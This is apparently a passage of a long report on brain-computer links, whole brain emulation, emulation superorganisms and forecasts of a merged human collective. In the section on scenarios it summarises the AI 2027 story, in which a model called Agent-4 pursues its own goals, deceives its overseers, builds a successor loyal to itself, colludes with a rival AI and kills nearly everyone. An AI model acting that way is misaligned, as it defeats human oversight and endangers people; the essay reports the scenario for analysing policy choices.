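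All these devices read from the brain. A shared mind would also need to write to it, and the successes so far in writing are simpler. Cochlear implants let many deaf people understand speech with only 16 to 22 electrodes, but they stimulate a nerve that already carries sound signals.

| Link | Channels | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet | Two senders | One yes or no from each sender per round |
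| Cochlear implant | 16–22 electrodes | Speech, in one direction |
| Electrode array in a 2006 trial | 96 electrodes | Control of a cursor and a robotic hand |
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 electrodes | Up to 8 bits per second of cursor control |
| Corpus callosum | 200–250 million fibres | Signals in both directions between the halves of a brain |

Even if each fibre of the corpus callosum carried just one useful bit per second, the bundle would carry 25 million times as much as the N1's cursor signal. Sotala and Valpola guess that coalescence would need at least millions of connections, and call the problem "merely one of scaling up". The number of electrodes in these two human devices rose from 96 in 2006 to 1,024 in 2024, when Neuralink first implanted the N1 in a person, which means it doubled about every 5.3 years. At the same pace, an implant would reach a million electrodes in the 2070s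 and 200 million around 2117. Two devices are weak evidence of a trend, and better manufacturing could easily speed up growth. But each added electrode needs power and space in living tissue, so the number could rise more slowly than that of transistors on a chip.

### Copying a brain into software

Emulation requires a detailed copy of the whole brain, but no electrodes in a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only needs to produce similar behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the chatbot will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it couldn't.

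The usual plan has three stages:

- Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
- Reconstruction. AI software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the points where neurons connect. People correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.
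- Simulation. A computer calculates how activity spreads through the connectome, ideally with a virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Scanning destroys the brain and shows only its structure. Researchers therefore also need recordings from living brains to find out how neurons behave.

A model of the fruit fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) shows how the last stage works. Each of its more than 127,000 neurons has a voltage that rises or falls with incoming signals and otherwise leaks back towards rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is

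effect = W × (number of synapses between them) × (+1 or −1)

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, and W is the same for the whole brain. Shiu's team chose W so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its top rate. W was the only number they adjusted, yet the model correctly predicted the roles of other neurons in feeding and grooming. But the model has no spontaneous activity and no direct electrical connections between neurons, and it mostly leaves out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

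Larger brains are much less well known:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best recording of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, several times | About half of the neurons |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, but not every neuron separately |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons |
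| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 neurons from a single probe |

The newest fly map covers a male's brain and nerve cord. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports roughly 150,000 neurons and over 300 million connections. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) gives 166,700 neurons. By either count, a human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons.

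Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. People spent 33 person-years correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, and at the same rate, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years.

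These prices are falling quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the price of correcting a mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that mapping the whole mouse brain would take about $100 million and five years. That is about $1.40 a neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost some $120 billion. It credits a gel that swells tissue so that ordinary light can show fine detail, proteins that give neurons distinct colours, and AI that traces neurons more accurately. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain for $100 million.

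Hardware is a smaller problem for brain emulation than data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, the state of a whole human brain would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best chips of 2025, fewer than large AI companies use. Human neurons may need more, and moving data between so many chips would be slow.

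The hardest problem is probably predicting behaviour from wiring. Biologists have had a map of the 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans since 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has tried to simulate the animal since 2011, but nobody has emulated it faithfully. When researchers stimulated worm neurons one by one and watched the others, signals often took routes that the map didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. In a mouse or a person, nobody can record every neuron, so researchers would have to infer how each one behaves from its shape and chemistry.

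A moving virtual animal can hide such gaps. The start-up Eon Systems says it has connected a fly brain model to a simulated body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model comes from Shiu's team and that Eon hadn't released the new connection to the body. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows why that connection matters. Tuthill's team attached the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual animal walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the brain it came from.

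After the male fly map came out in 2026, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these virtual flies worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one piece of music, couldn't handle others, and made little use of visual input.

### Whether the person survives

Even a perfect emulation would not settle whether the upload is the person who was scanned. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats this question separately from whether an upload would be conscious.

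Chalmers answers yes to the first question, using a gradual replacement argument. If doctors replaced a person's neurons one at a time with parts that did exactly the same job, she would behave as before and report no change. If she ended up without consciousness, it must have either vanished suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or faded while she insisted that everything was normal. He finds both hard to believe. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue can accept the fading, and no instrument could show who was right.

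Chalmers is less sure about identity. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital Dave. Most people would say that the man in the chair is still Dave and the program is a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the man should turn the copy into Dave. But suppose doctors instead replace 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. No single month seems to end his life, so the digital Dave at the end seems to be the same person. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive even a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one, and he considers gradual replacement safest. An exocortex that slowly took over would be closer to gradual replacement.

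Sotala and Valpola call the result of merging two people, Albert and Bob, "Albob". If Albert and Bob were each the same person as Albob, they would also have been the same person as each other, which they weren't. So at most one of them can strictly be Albob, and there is no good reason to choose either. Albob would remember both lives and might feel like both men. That could satisfy someone who cares about memories, but someone who wants to remain a separate person would have good reason to refuse the merger.

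These disputes affect how many people would join. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and 31% thought the person dies. Even if only people who hold the first view took part, they could still start a collective, because copying needs few volunteers.

### Shulman's superorganisms

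Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulations could form close collectives without merging at all. By a superorganism he means a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, rather as worker bees do for a hive. His argument runs:

1. Once one emulation exists, anyone with enough hardware can copy it cheaply.
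2. Copies of one person begin with the same memories, loyalties and values. An employer can test a few of them thoroughly and know what to expect from the rest.
3. Some people would let a copy of themselves be deleted, perhaps because they think of it as losing a day's memories, or because they care more about a cause than about surviving.
4. Such a group can save its best worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. It can also try thousands of ways of teaching her and keep only the best results.
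5. Regular resets to the saved version stop the copies' values from drifting apart, so they can trust each other without courts or police.
6. The group is therefore more productive than emulations who want to stay alive, and competition leaves it with most of the jobs and hardware.

The last step depends on wages. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $1.00 an hour and a member of a superorganism earns $1.10. As long as hardware rents for less than $1.10 an hour, making more copies of the superorganism's members is profitable, and the added copies bid up the rent. When the rent reaches $1.10, the superorganism breaks even but the ordinary emulation can't afford to run, so a 10% advantage is enough to take the whole market. Shulman thinks the real advantage could be severalfold for short tasks, because people spend much of their time tired, distracted or asleep.

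He expects the same pressure between countries. A government could protect ordinary emulations, but if economies doubled in weeks, a country without such rules might soon be far ahead. That country might also be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants, individuals would have strong reason not to attack, while a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

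The same abilities could make agreements easier. Rival superorganisms could send inspectors into each other's territory and reset them after each visit, so they brought back no secrets except evidence of cheating. This would make it easier to check compliance, which rival companies and countries now find difficult, but it would also help a tyrant watch every citizen.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since 1994, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that he doubts shared values are as easy to achieve or as useful as Shulman thinks. In nature and in business, loyalty is usually strong in small groups and weak in large ones. The cells of one animal cooperate better than the members of a species, and a team cooperates better than a nation. People with identical values can also coordinate badly, for instance if they don't know what the others are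 doing.

Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would have a fixed budget and would end when the money ran out. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by strangers, and it would take little extra effort to apply the same rights among copies of one person.

His best objection concerns learning. Suppose a thousand copies of an engineer each learn a different job. The group loses 999 sets of skills if it resets them all to one version, but if it keeps them all, they grow apart, and their values may too. Shulman's groups can save a new version after each period of training, but they can't combine what two copies have learned separately. Mind coalescence would help, since copies who could merge their memories could specialise and still end up as one mind. But Sotala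 and Valpola leave open whether knowledge can move between minds without values moving too, and until that is answered, nobody can be sure that the merged version would be as trustworthy as the original.

Hanson and Shulman disagree mostly about how large groups of emulated minds would become. Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would find it easier to coordinate, and expects organisations somewhat larger than today's. Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate whole economies and perhaps combine into a single world power. Even a firm staffed by ten thousand copies of one lawyer would count as an emulation collective if it acted as a single agent. Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt that one such group would absorb the rest, but not to doubt that many would exist.

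Besides competition, Shulman's conclusion requires that emulations live on wages, that owners can make as many copies as they like, and that no authority can reach everyone. In the example above, an ordinary emulation would survive if it received an extra 10 cents an hour from shares or a tax on hardware. But if people could copy themselves freely and every copy received the payment, the total would grow without limit. Protecting ordinary emulations therefore requires limits on copying as well as money. Shulman is right that a single country might find such limits expensive, but they would be easier to enforce at the beginning, when emulations would need rare equipment and only a few people would have been scanned.

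### Decisions that could favour or block each route

Medical regulators make the first decisions about linked brains. In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test a new implant in people, and the agency weighs the risks against the benefits. Someone who can't move may gain a great deal from controlling a cursor, so a trial can be worth the danger of brain surgery. A healthy couple who want to share their thoughts would face that danger without treating an illness. If regulators approve implants only for patients, the technology can still improve, but few people would be able to form a collective. Rules that allowed enhancement would widen access, but they would also create the pressure to merge that worries Sotala and Valpola. They ask whether the law should restrict merging if employers begin to prefer people who have merged.

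Consent is unusually hard to define when two people can read each other's memories. A doctor who linked her brain to a friend's might reveal her patients' secrets without their consent. Chile, Colorado and California already protect data from the brain, but those laws don't settle who is bound by a contract that a merged mind signed, or whether forcing someone to merge is murder. A sensible early rule would allow only links that either person can end alone. That would rule out the tightest mergers until researchers knew whether two minds could separate safely.

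Emulation would require deciding who may make a copy and whether deleting one is killing. If the law treated each copy as a person with a right to keep running, a superorganism couldn't delete its workers after every job, and much of the advantage Shulman describes would disappear. The advantage would be largest if a company owned the copies it made. Consent given before copying is a weak protection, since the copy who faces deletion may feel differently from the person who signed. Shulman also thinks the character of the first emulations matters, because later ones may be their copies. Whoever chose the first volunteers could then influence the values of a very large population.

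Funding may have the most effect in the near term. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If a mouse connectome costs $100 million, a single foundation could decide whether it exists in five years or in twenty. By the measure of steerability used earlier, such a donor has far more influence over when emulation arrives than over when advanced AI does, since companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

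### What advanced AI would change

AI is already speeding up emulation. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google, can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced brain tissue per hour. If that is the speed of one copy of the program, one copy would take about 850 years to check a mouse brain, but a thousand copies could finish in less than a year. A human brain would take one copy roughly 2.4 million years. Buying enough computers could still solve that problem, whereas training enough people to check the tracing by hand would be hopeless.

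Implants would benefit less from AI, which could design better electrodes and decode their signals, but tissue would still have to heal, trials would have to follow patients for years, and a brain would have to learn to use the device. If an exocortex needed twenty years of research followed by five years of trials and learning, AI that made the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 25 years to seven. Even instant research would leave the five years of trials and learning. Sotala and Valpola expected the exocortex to arrive before emulation because it would attract medical funding. Fast AI could reverse that order, since two emulations in one computer can link up without surgery.

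But AI that could do all this would also remove much of the reason to do it. Shulman assumes that emulations are the cheapest workers available. AI companies can already start thousands of copies of one model, end each when its task is done, and start again from the same saved version, without having to persuade a human volunteer to accept deletion. If such a model does an engineer's job for less than her emulation does, it displaces the emulation for the same economic reason that a superorganism displaces individuals, and the winning collective would contain no people.

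The remaining reasons to link or upload would be personal. A paralysed patient would still want to speak, and a dying one might want to go on living as software. Some people might want a faster mind so they could follow what AI systems were doing and keep some influence over it. A better implant would help only partly, because the brain would still think at its old speed. An emulated person could think faster, but she would run on the same hardware as the AI systems she supervised, so any advantage over them would have to come from her judgement or values.

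## What forecasts and scenarios say about the probability

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether people will link or merge their minds into a transhuman collective. Forecasters have estimated the chances of some things such a collective would need, such as human-level AI and mind uploading. The best available figures therefore come from related questions, and the exact wording of those questions matters a lot.

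### Forecasts of uploading

Most of the neighbouring questions are on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will mind uploading have happened five years after AGI? | 4.5% | 85 | October 2026 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | 0.5% | 92 | October 2026 |
| How long after weak AGI will the first superintelligent AI arrive? | 28.1 months | 357 | October 2026 |
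| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 1% | 434 | October 2025 |
| When will someone first emulate a human brain in full? | November 2073 | 173 | October 2025 |

Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) posed the question at the top of the table, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In November 2025 the forecast was 1%, from 76 people. In a group this small, a few people could have caused the later rise to 4.5%. At the time of the 1% forecast, the site's users gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, so they weren't sceptical about everything AGI might do.

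The 4.5% forecast is also conditional on AGI having arrived without causing human extinction, under the rules of Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the series that includes this question. In October 2026 the site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, meaning a 50% chance of arrival by then. Together, the two forecasts imply roughly a 2% chance that AGI arrives by that date and uploading follows within five years.

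The 1% for emulation comes from Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* requires the emulated person to be functioning, lasting and sane, and to appear before any other digital system that equals people in most core mental abilities. If neither has appeared by 2060, the question has no answer. The 1% is the forecast chance that emulation will come first, so emulation could still arrive a year after ordinary AI without contradicting it.

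Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gives 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median estimate for the necessary technology as 2064. Users of a small play-money market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, put the chance of success before 2040 at 10%. The market's strict criteria require a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's cells and synapses, and software that preserves memory and personality.

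These forecasts don't fit together well. In October 2026 Metaculus users expected the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030, which is ten months before their date for the first general AI system. The criteria explain part of the mismatch, because the general system must also do physical work, such as assembling a model car. Different people also answered each question, and medians don't simply add up. Many of the people who forecast full emulation in 2073 probably weren't counting on help from superintelligence, because if it came in 2030, machines far better than any scientist would exist for over forty years before anyone emulated a brain.

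Two smaller Metaculus questions are relevant to how large an emulation collective might be. On one, 52 forecasters expected that if someone emulates a whole brain by 2100, at most about 75,000 to 94,000 people would upload in any five-year period. On the other question, 41 forecasters expected the first emulation to cost $7,620 for each hour it experiences. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year would cost about $15 million, which is too much to staff an office with copies. Shulman's superorganisms would be practical only after the cost had fallen a long way.

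Even a correct forecast of uploading would be little evidence of how likely a collective is, because uploaded people could live separate lives and remain separate minds. None of these forecasts covers linked brains.

### What the expert surveys measured

Surveys of experts mostly cover the transition rather than what would follow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's views on AGI from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have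 an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

Such a system could exist without a singularity. The panel also forecast where AI would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. The Level 10 forecast is probably the closest any of these surveys comes to estimating the chance of a singularity by a particular date, though the scale doesn't mention greater-than-human minds.

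AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the largest of the recent surveys. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to almost 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

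The researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 that date had been 2061. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, but the wording of the questions is at least part of the reason.

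AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors reported that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

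Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question before the event, gave a mean of 50.5%, while researchers in 2023 had given 16.2%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most. But even in a representative sample, if the question were about everyone merging into one mind, some respondents would call that the end of the human species and others would call it the next stage.

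In 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts a more direct question about control: whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no, according to the report published in February 2023. Pew doesn't treat these experts as a representative sample. The question was also about the design of everyday systems, and people could lose easy control over loan applications or news feeds but still vote on whether to build a superintelligence.

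Only Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions. They polled 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose several approaches, and 29% chose whole brain emulation. The share was 46% among people who had attended two conferences on AGI and zero among the most-cited AI authors. The conference group cast about two thirds of all the votes for emulation, so the overall figure mostly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom invited.

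Those votes were also not forecasts that emulation would come first, since a researcher might expect brain scans to inspire better software without expecting anyone to run a copy of a person. The respondents' foresight seems limited, as only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, and more chose cognitive science.

The definition of AGI can change experts' answers about when it arrives, even when they have seen the same AI systems. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that it already exists, though the sample is small and may not be typical. By contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's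 panel, which used a stricter definition, placed AGI 24 years in the future.

### Scenarios and the decisions in them

A forecast gives the probability of an event, however the event comes about. A scenario describes one way it might come about, in enough detail for a reader to see which decisions matter. That detail makes the scenario useful for planning but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

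The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In their story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next. By the autumn of 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person. China has stolen an earlier model and is only a few months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working towards its own goals, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

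The story has a different ending for each decision:

- If the committee races on, the company makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and people gradually trust that successor with the economy and the army. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.
- If the committee slows down, it restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and confirms that the model has been deceiving them. The company goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The United States still gets a superintelligence, one that obeys the committee, and reaches an agreement with China. People grow rich and begin to settle the solar system, though a very small group has had control of the most powerful technology in history.

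In the story, the committee's choice decides between extinction and survival, so the steerability of extinction is 100 percentage points. In the real world it would be much lower, because humanity might survive a reckless choice or go extinct despite a careful one. The story is more useful for showing that one meeting could matter this much only if the lead is short, people can still switch the model off, and the evidence arrives in time.

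Neither ending leads to a transhuman collective. In the racing ending, the AI kills people, and its robots scan their brains and store the copies for possible study or revival. The technology for a collective of brain emulations exists in that ending, but nobody is left with the power to form one.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017). In some, people live under a superintelligent ruler, keep a superintelligence as a slave, or survive like animals in a zoo. In others, machines replace people, either by conquest or as heirs people are proud of. Some outcomes have no superintelligence because a surveillance state forbids the research, society returns to simpler technology, or people destroy themselves first.

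People and machines merge in two of Tegmark's twelve outcomes. His "libertarian utopia" has ordinary people, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent machines living side by side, with property rights to keep the peace. His "egalitarian utopia" also includes cyborgs and uploads, but it abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. Both describe how different kinds of individuals could get along, and a collective might form in either, but neither requires one. Tegmark chose the outcomes to cover many possibilities and didn't claim that they were equally likely, so two out of twelve doesn't mean a probability of 17%.

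Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' statements about AI into three doctrines. Some experts expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. Some expect people to lose control of it and die out or lose power permanently. Others expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning civilisation. None of these outcomes is a merger of people and machines, which helps explain why nobody has surveyed experts about a merger but doesn't make one improbable.

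### How far to trust the numbers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent assessment of such forecasts. Language models drafted most of its text from the lead researcher's outlines. The researchers then checked the drafts and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. They say that they verified every citation and that any remaining errors don't affect their conclusions.

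Their main concern is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but AGI can arrive only once, and on most definitions it hasn't yet. If uploading doesn't happen within five years of AGI, that will be compatible with both the 2025 forecast of 1% and the 2026 forecast of 4.5%. Telling which forecast was better would take many similar questions. Out of a hundred such events, about one would happen if 1% were the right probability, and four or five if 4.5% were.

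Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. Even short-term forecasts can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured in hours of expert work, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

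Forecasters have also erred by expecting progress too soon. By late 2025, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues trust the general shift towards earlier dates, which several methods show, more than any particular year. This is sensible, although the methods aren't fully independent, because the people who use them read each other's work.

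Forecasts can change what they predict, and forecasts of a singularity might do so too. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and the chip industry then used this trend to plan its investments. Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace with the trend. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 instead frightened governments into restricting research, and this delayed AGI, the forecast would look bad even if it had been well founded.

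The most important gap for steering is the lack of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. She needs one forecast with the policy and another without it. METR (2025) describes a small step in this direction, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI might speed up progress and affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, but their forecasts can show where informed people disagree.

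Conditional forecasts can mislead as well. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or tense. Governments have a 60% chance of signing an AI treaty in a calm world and a 10% chance in a tense one. The chance of disaster is 10% in the calm world and 30% in the tense one, and the treaty has no effect on it. An accurate forecaster would still put the chance of disaster at about 13% if governments sign and 24% if they don't, because governments are more likely to sign in a calm world. The 11-point difference doesn't measure steerability, since bringing about the treaty would leave the risk unchanged.

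### A chain of four conditions

Without a direct forecast, someone can still estimate the chance of a linked-brain or emulation collective by breaking it into parts. Take the year 2100 as a deadline, and suppose that the collective forms only if all of these happen:

- T: the transition to greater-than-human intelligence occurs.
- S: people survive it and keep a say in what happens.
- W: the technology for linking or emulating minds works.
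- J: enough people join, and they integrate closely enough to act as one system.

The probability is then

P(collective) = P(T) × P(S if T) × P(W if T and S) × P(J if T, S and W)

Each number is the probability that a condition holds if the earlier ones do, which matters because the conditions affect one another. Brain emulation is more likely to work by 2100 if superintelligent machines are there to help. But it may then be less likely that anyone joins, since machines would do most of the work for which employers might have wanted emulations.

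Here are two sets of inputs, one for a doubter and one for an optimist. They are illustrations and nobody has measured them:

| Condition | Doubter | Optimist | Optimist's figure divided by doubter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition occurs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| People survive with a say | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Technology works | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Enough people join | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Collective forms | 0.15% | about 32% | 216 |

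The doubter's and the optimist's estimates differ by a factor of 216, although neither holds an extreme view on any single condition. Most of the difference comes from the technology and from people's willingness to join. The transition contributes least, although experts are asked about it most often. Even if they agreed on the chance of a singularity, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 120.

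For someone who finds both sets equally plausible, the correct average depends on whether the inputs are linked. If either the doubter or the optimist is right about every condition, with even odds, the answer is the plain average of 0.15% and 32%, or about 16%. If each condition is equally likely to take either figure, independently of the others, the answer is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.3, or just under 6%. The geometric mean of 0.15% and 32%, about 2%, is too low in both cases.

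Another weakness of long chains is that almost anything looks unlikely after enough multiplication. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which works out to about 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Similarly, if people are still in charge after a singularity, they are probably good at managing dangerous technology, and might also be good at making brain links safe.

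### What evidence could narrow each number

Surveys allow a rough estimate for the transition. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 75% chance that, once machines could do most human jobs, far more capable ones would follow within thirty years. Multiplying the two gives 60%, but the surveys were thirteen years apart and asked different groups, who had different definitions in mind. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would give better evidence.

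Portfolio reports a mean probability of 18.3% for extinction or severe disempowerment, but that figure includes worlds where no transition happens. If the transition has a 60% chance and all the risk comes from worlds where it happens, the risk given a transition is 18.3/60, or about 30%, leaving about a 70% chance of avoiding both outcomes. Keeping a say in decisions requires more than that, because people could be safe and comfortable but have no influence. Researchers could learn more by testing whether alignment methods work on tasks that people can't easily check, and by watching which decisions governments and companies hand over to AI.

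People could learn most about the technology from animal experiments. Researchers haven't faithfully emulated even a worm, and Asimov Press calls human emulation within a lifetime a monumental task. An emulated mouse that remembered a maze the living mouse had learned would justify a large increase in the estimate. So would an implant that could write detailed information into a brain as well as read from it. If mouse emulations kept failing despite complete maps and plenty of help from AI, the estimate should fall.

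Willingness to join is the least studied of the four. Pollsters could ask people whether they would accept a link they could end at any time, and whether they would accept one they couldn't. The answers would be weak evidence, since people often change their minds about a technology once their friends use it. It would be more informative to see what people do, such as how many healthy people pay for brain implants once regulators allow them to, and whether pairs who try a link keep using it.

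People who joined a linked-brain collective might still not keep up with the machines. Chalmers thinks keeping up would probably require giving up their biological brains entirely, which many of them might refuse to do.

### How the definition moves the answer

All these estimates concern linked brains and emulations. A network collective needs neither. Wikipedia and the sciences more or less pass reasonable tests for a collective mind already. On a loose enough definition, then, the probability is 100%, and on a stricter one it can be very small:

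| What counts as the collective | What still has to happen | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A group that can do what no member could do alone | Nothing | 100% |
| A superhuman network in which people still do part of the thinking | The transition, survival with a say, and people staying useful | 1.5% to 73% |
| Linked brains or emulations that act as one | All four conditions | 0.15% to 32% |
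| One such mind that includes most people | All four conditions, and most people joining the same mind | 0.015% to 3% |

The figures for the superhuman network are calculated from the earlier inputs for the transition and for survival, plus a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that people remain part of the network's thinking. The figures for a mind that includes most people are based on the assumption that one collective in ten would grow that large.

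The choice of definition changes the estimate much more than new survey results do. Between 2023 and 2024, the median researcher's estimate of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. If the optimist had used those figures directly, lowering the chance of survival from 95% to 90%, the estimate for linked brains or emulations would have fallen from 34% to 32%. Switching to the loosest definition could raise the same estimate to 100%, and requiring most of humanity to join could cut it to 3%. Two people who quote very different probabilities may therefore agree about every technology involved, and should compare definitions before evidence.

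### From a probability to a measure of steerability

The same product can show how much a policy would matter. Suppose a policy raises the chance that people keep a say by 10 percentage points and changes nothing else. For the optimist, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the chance of a collective from 28.8% to 32.4%, so its steerability with respect to that policy is 3.6 points. For the doubter, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts it from 0.1% to 0.15%, or 0.05 points, because the doubter expects other obstacles to stop the collective anyway.

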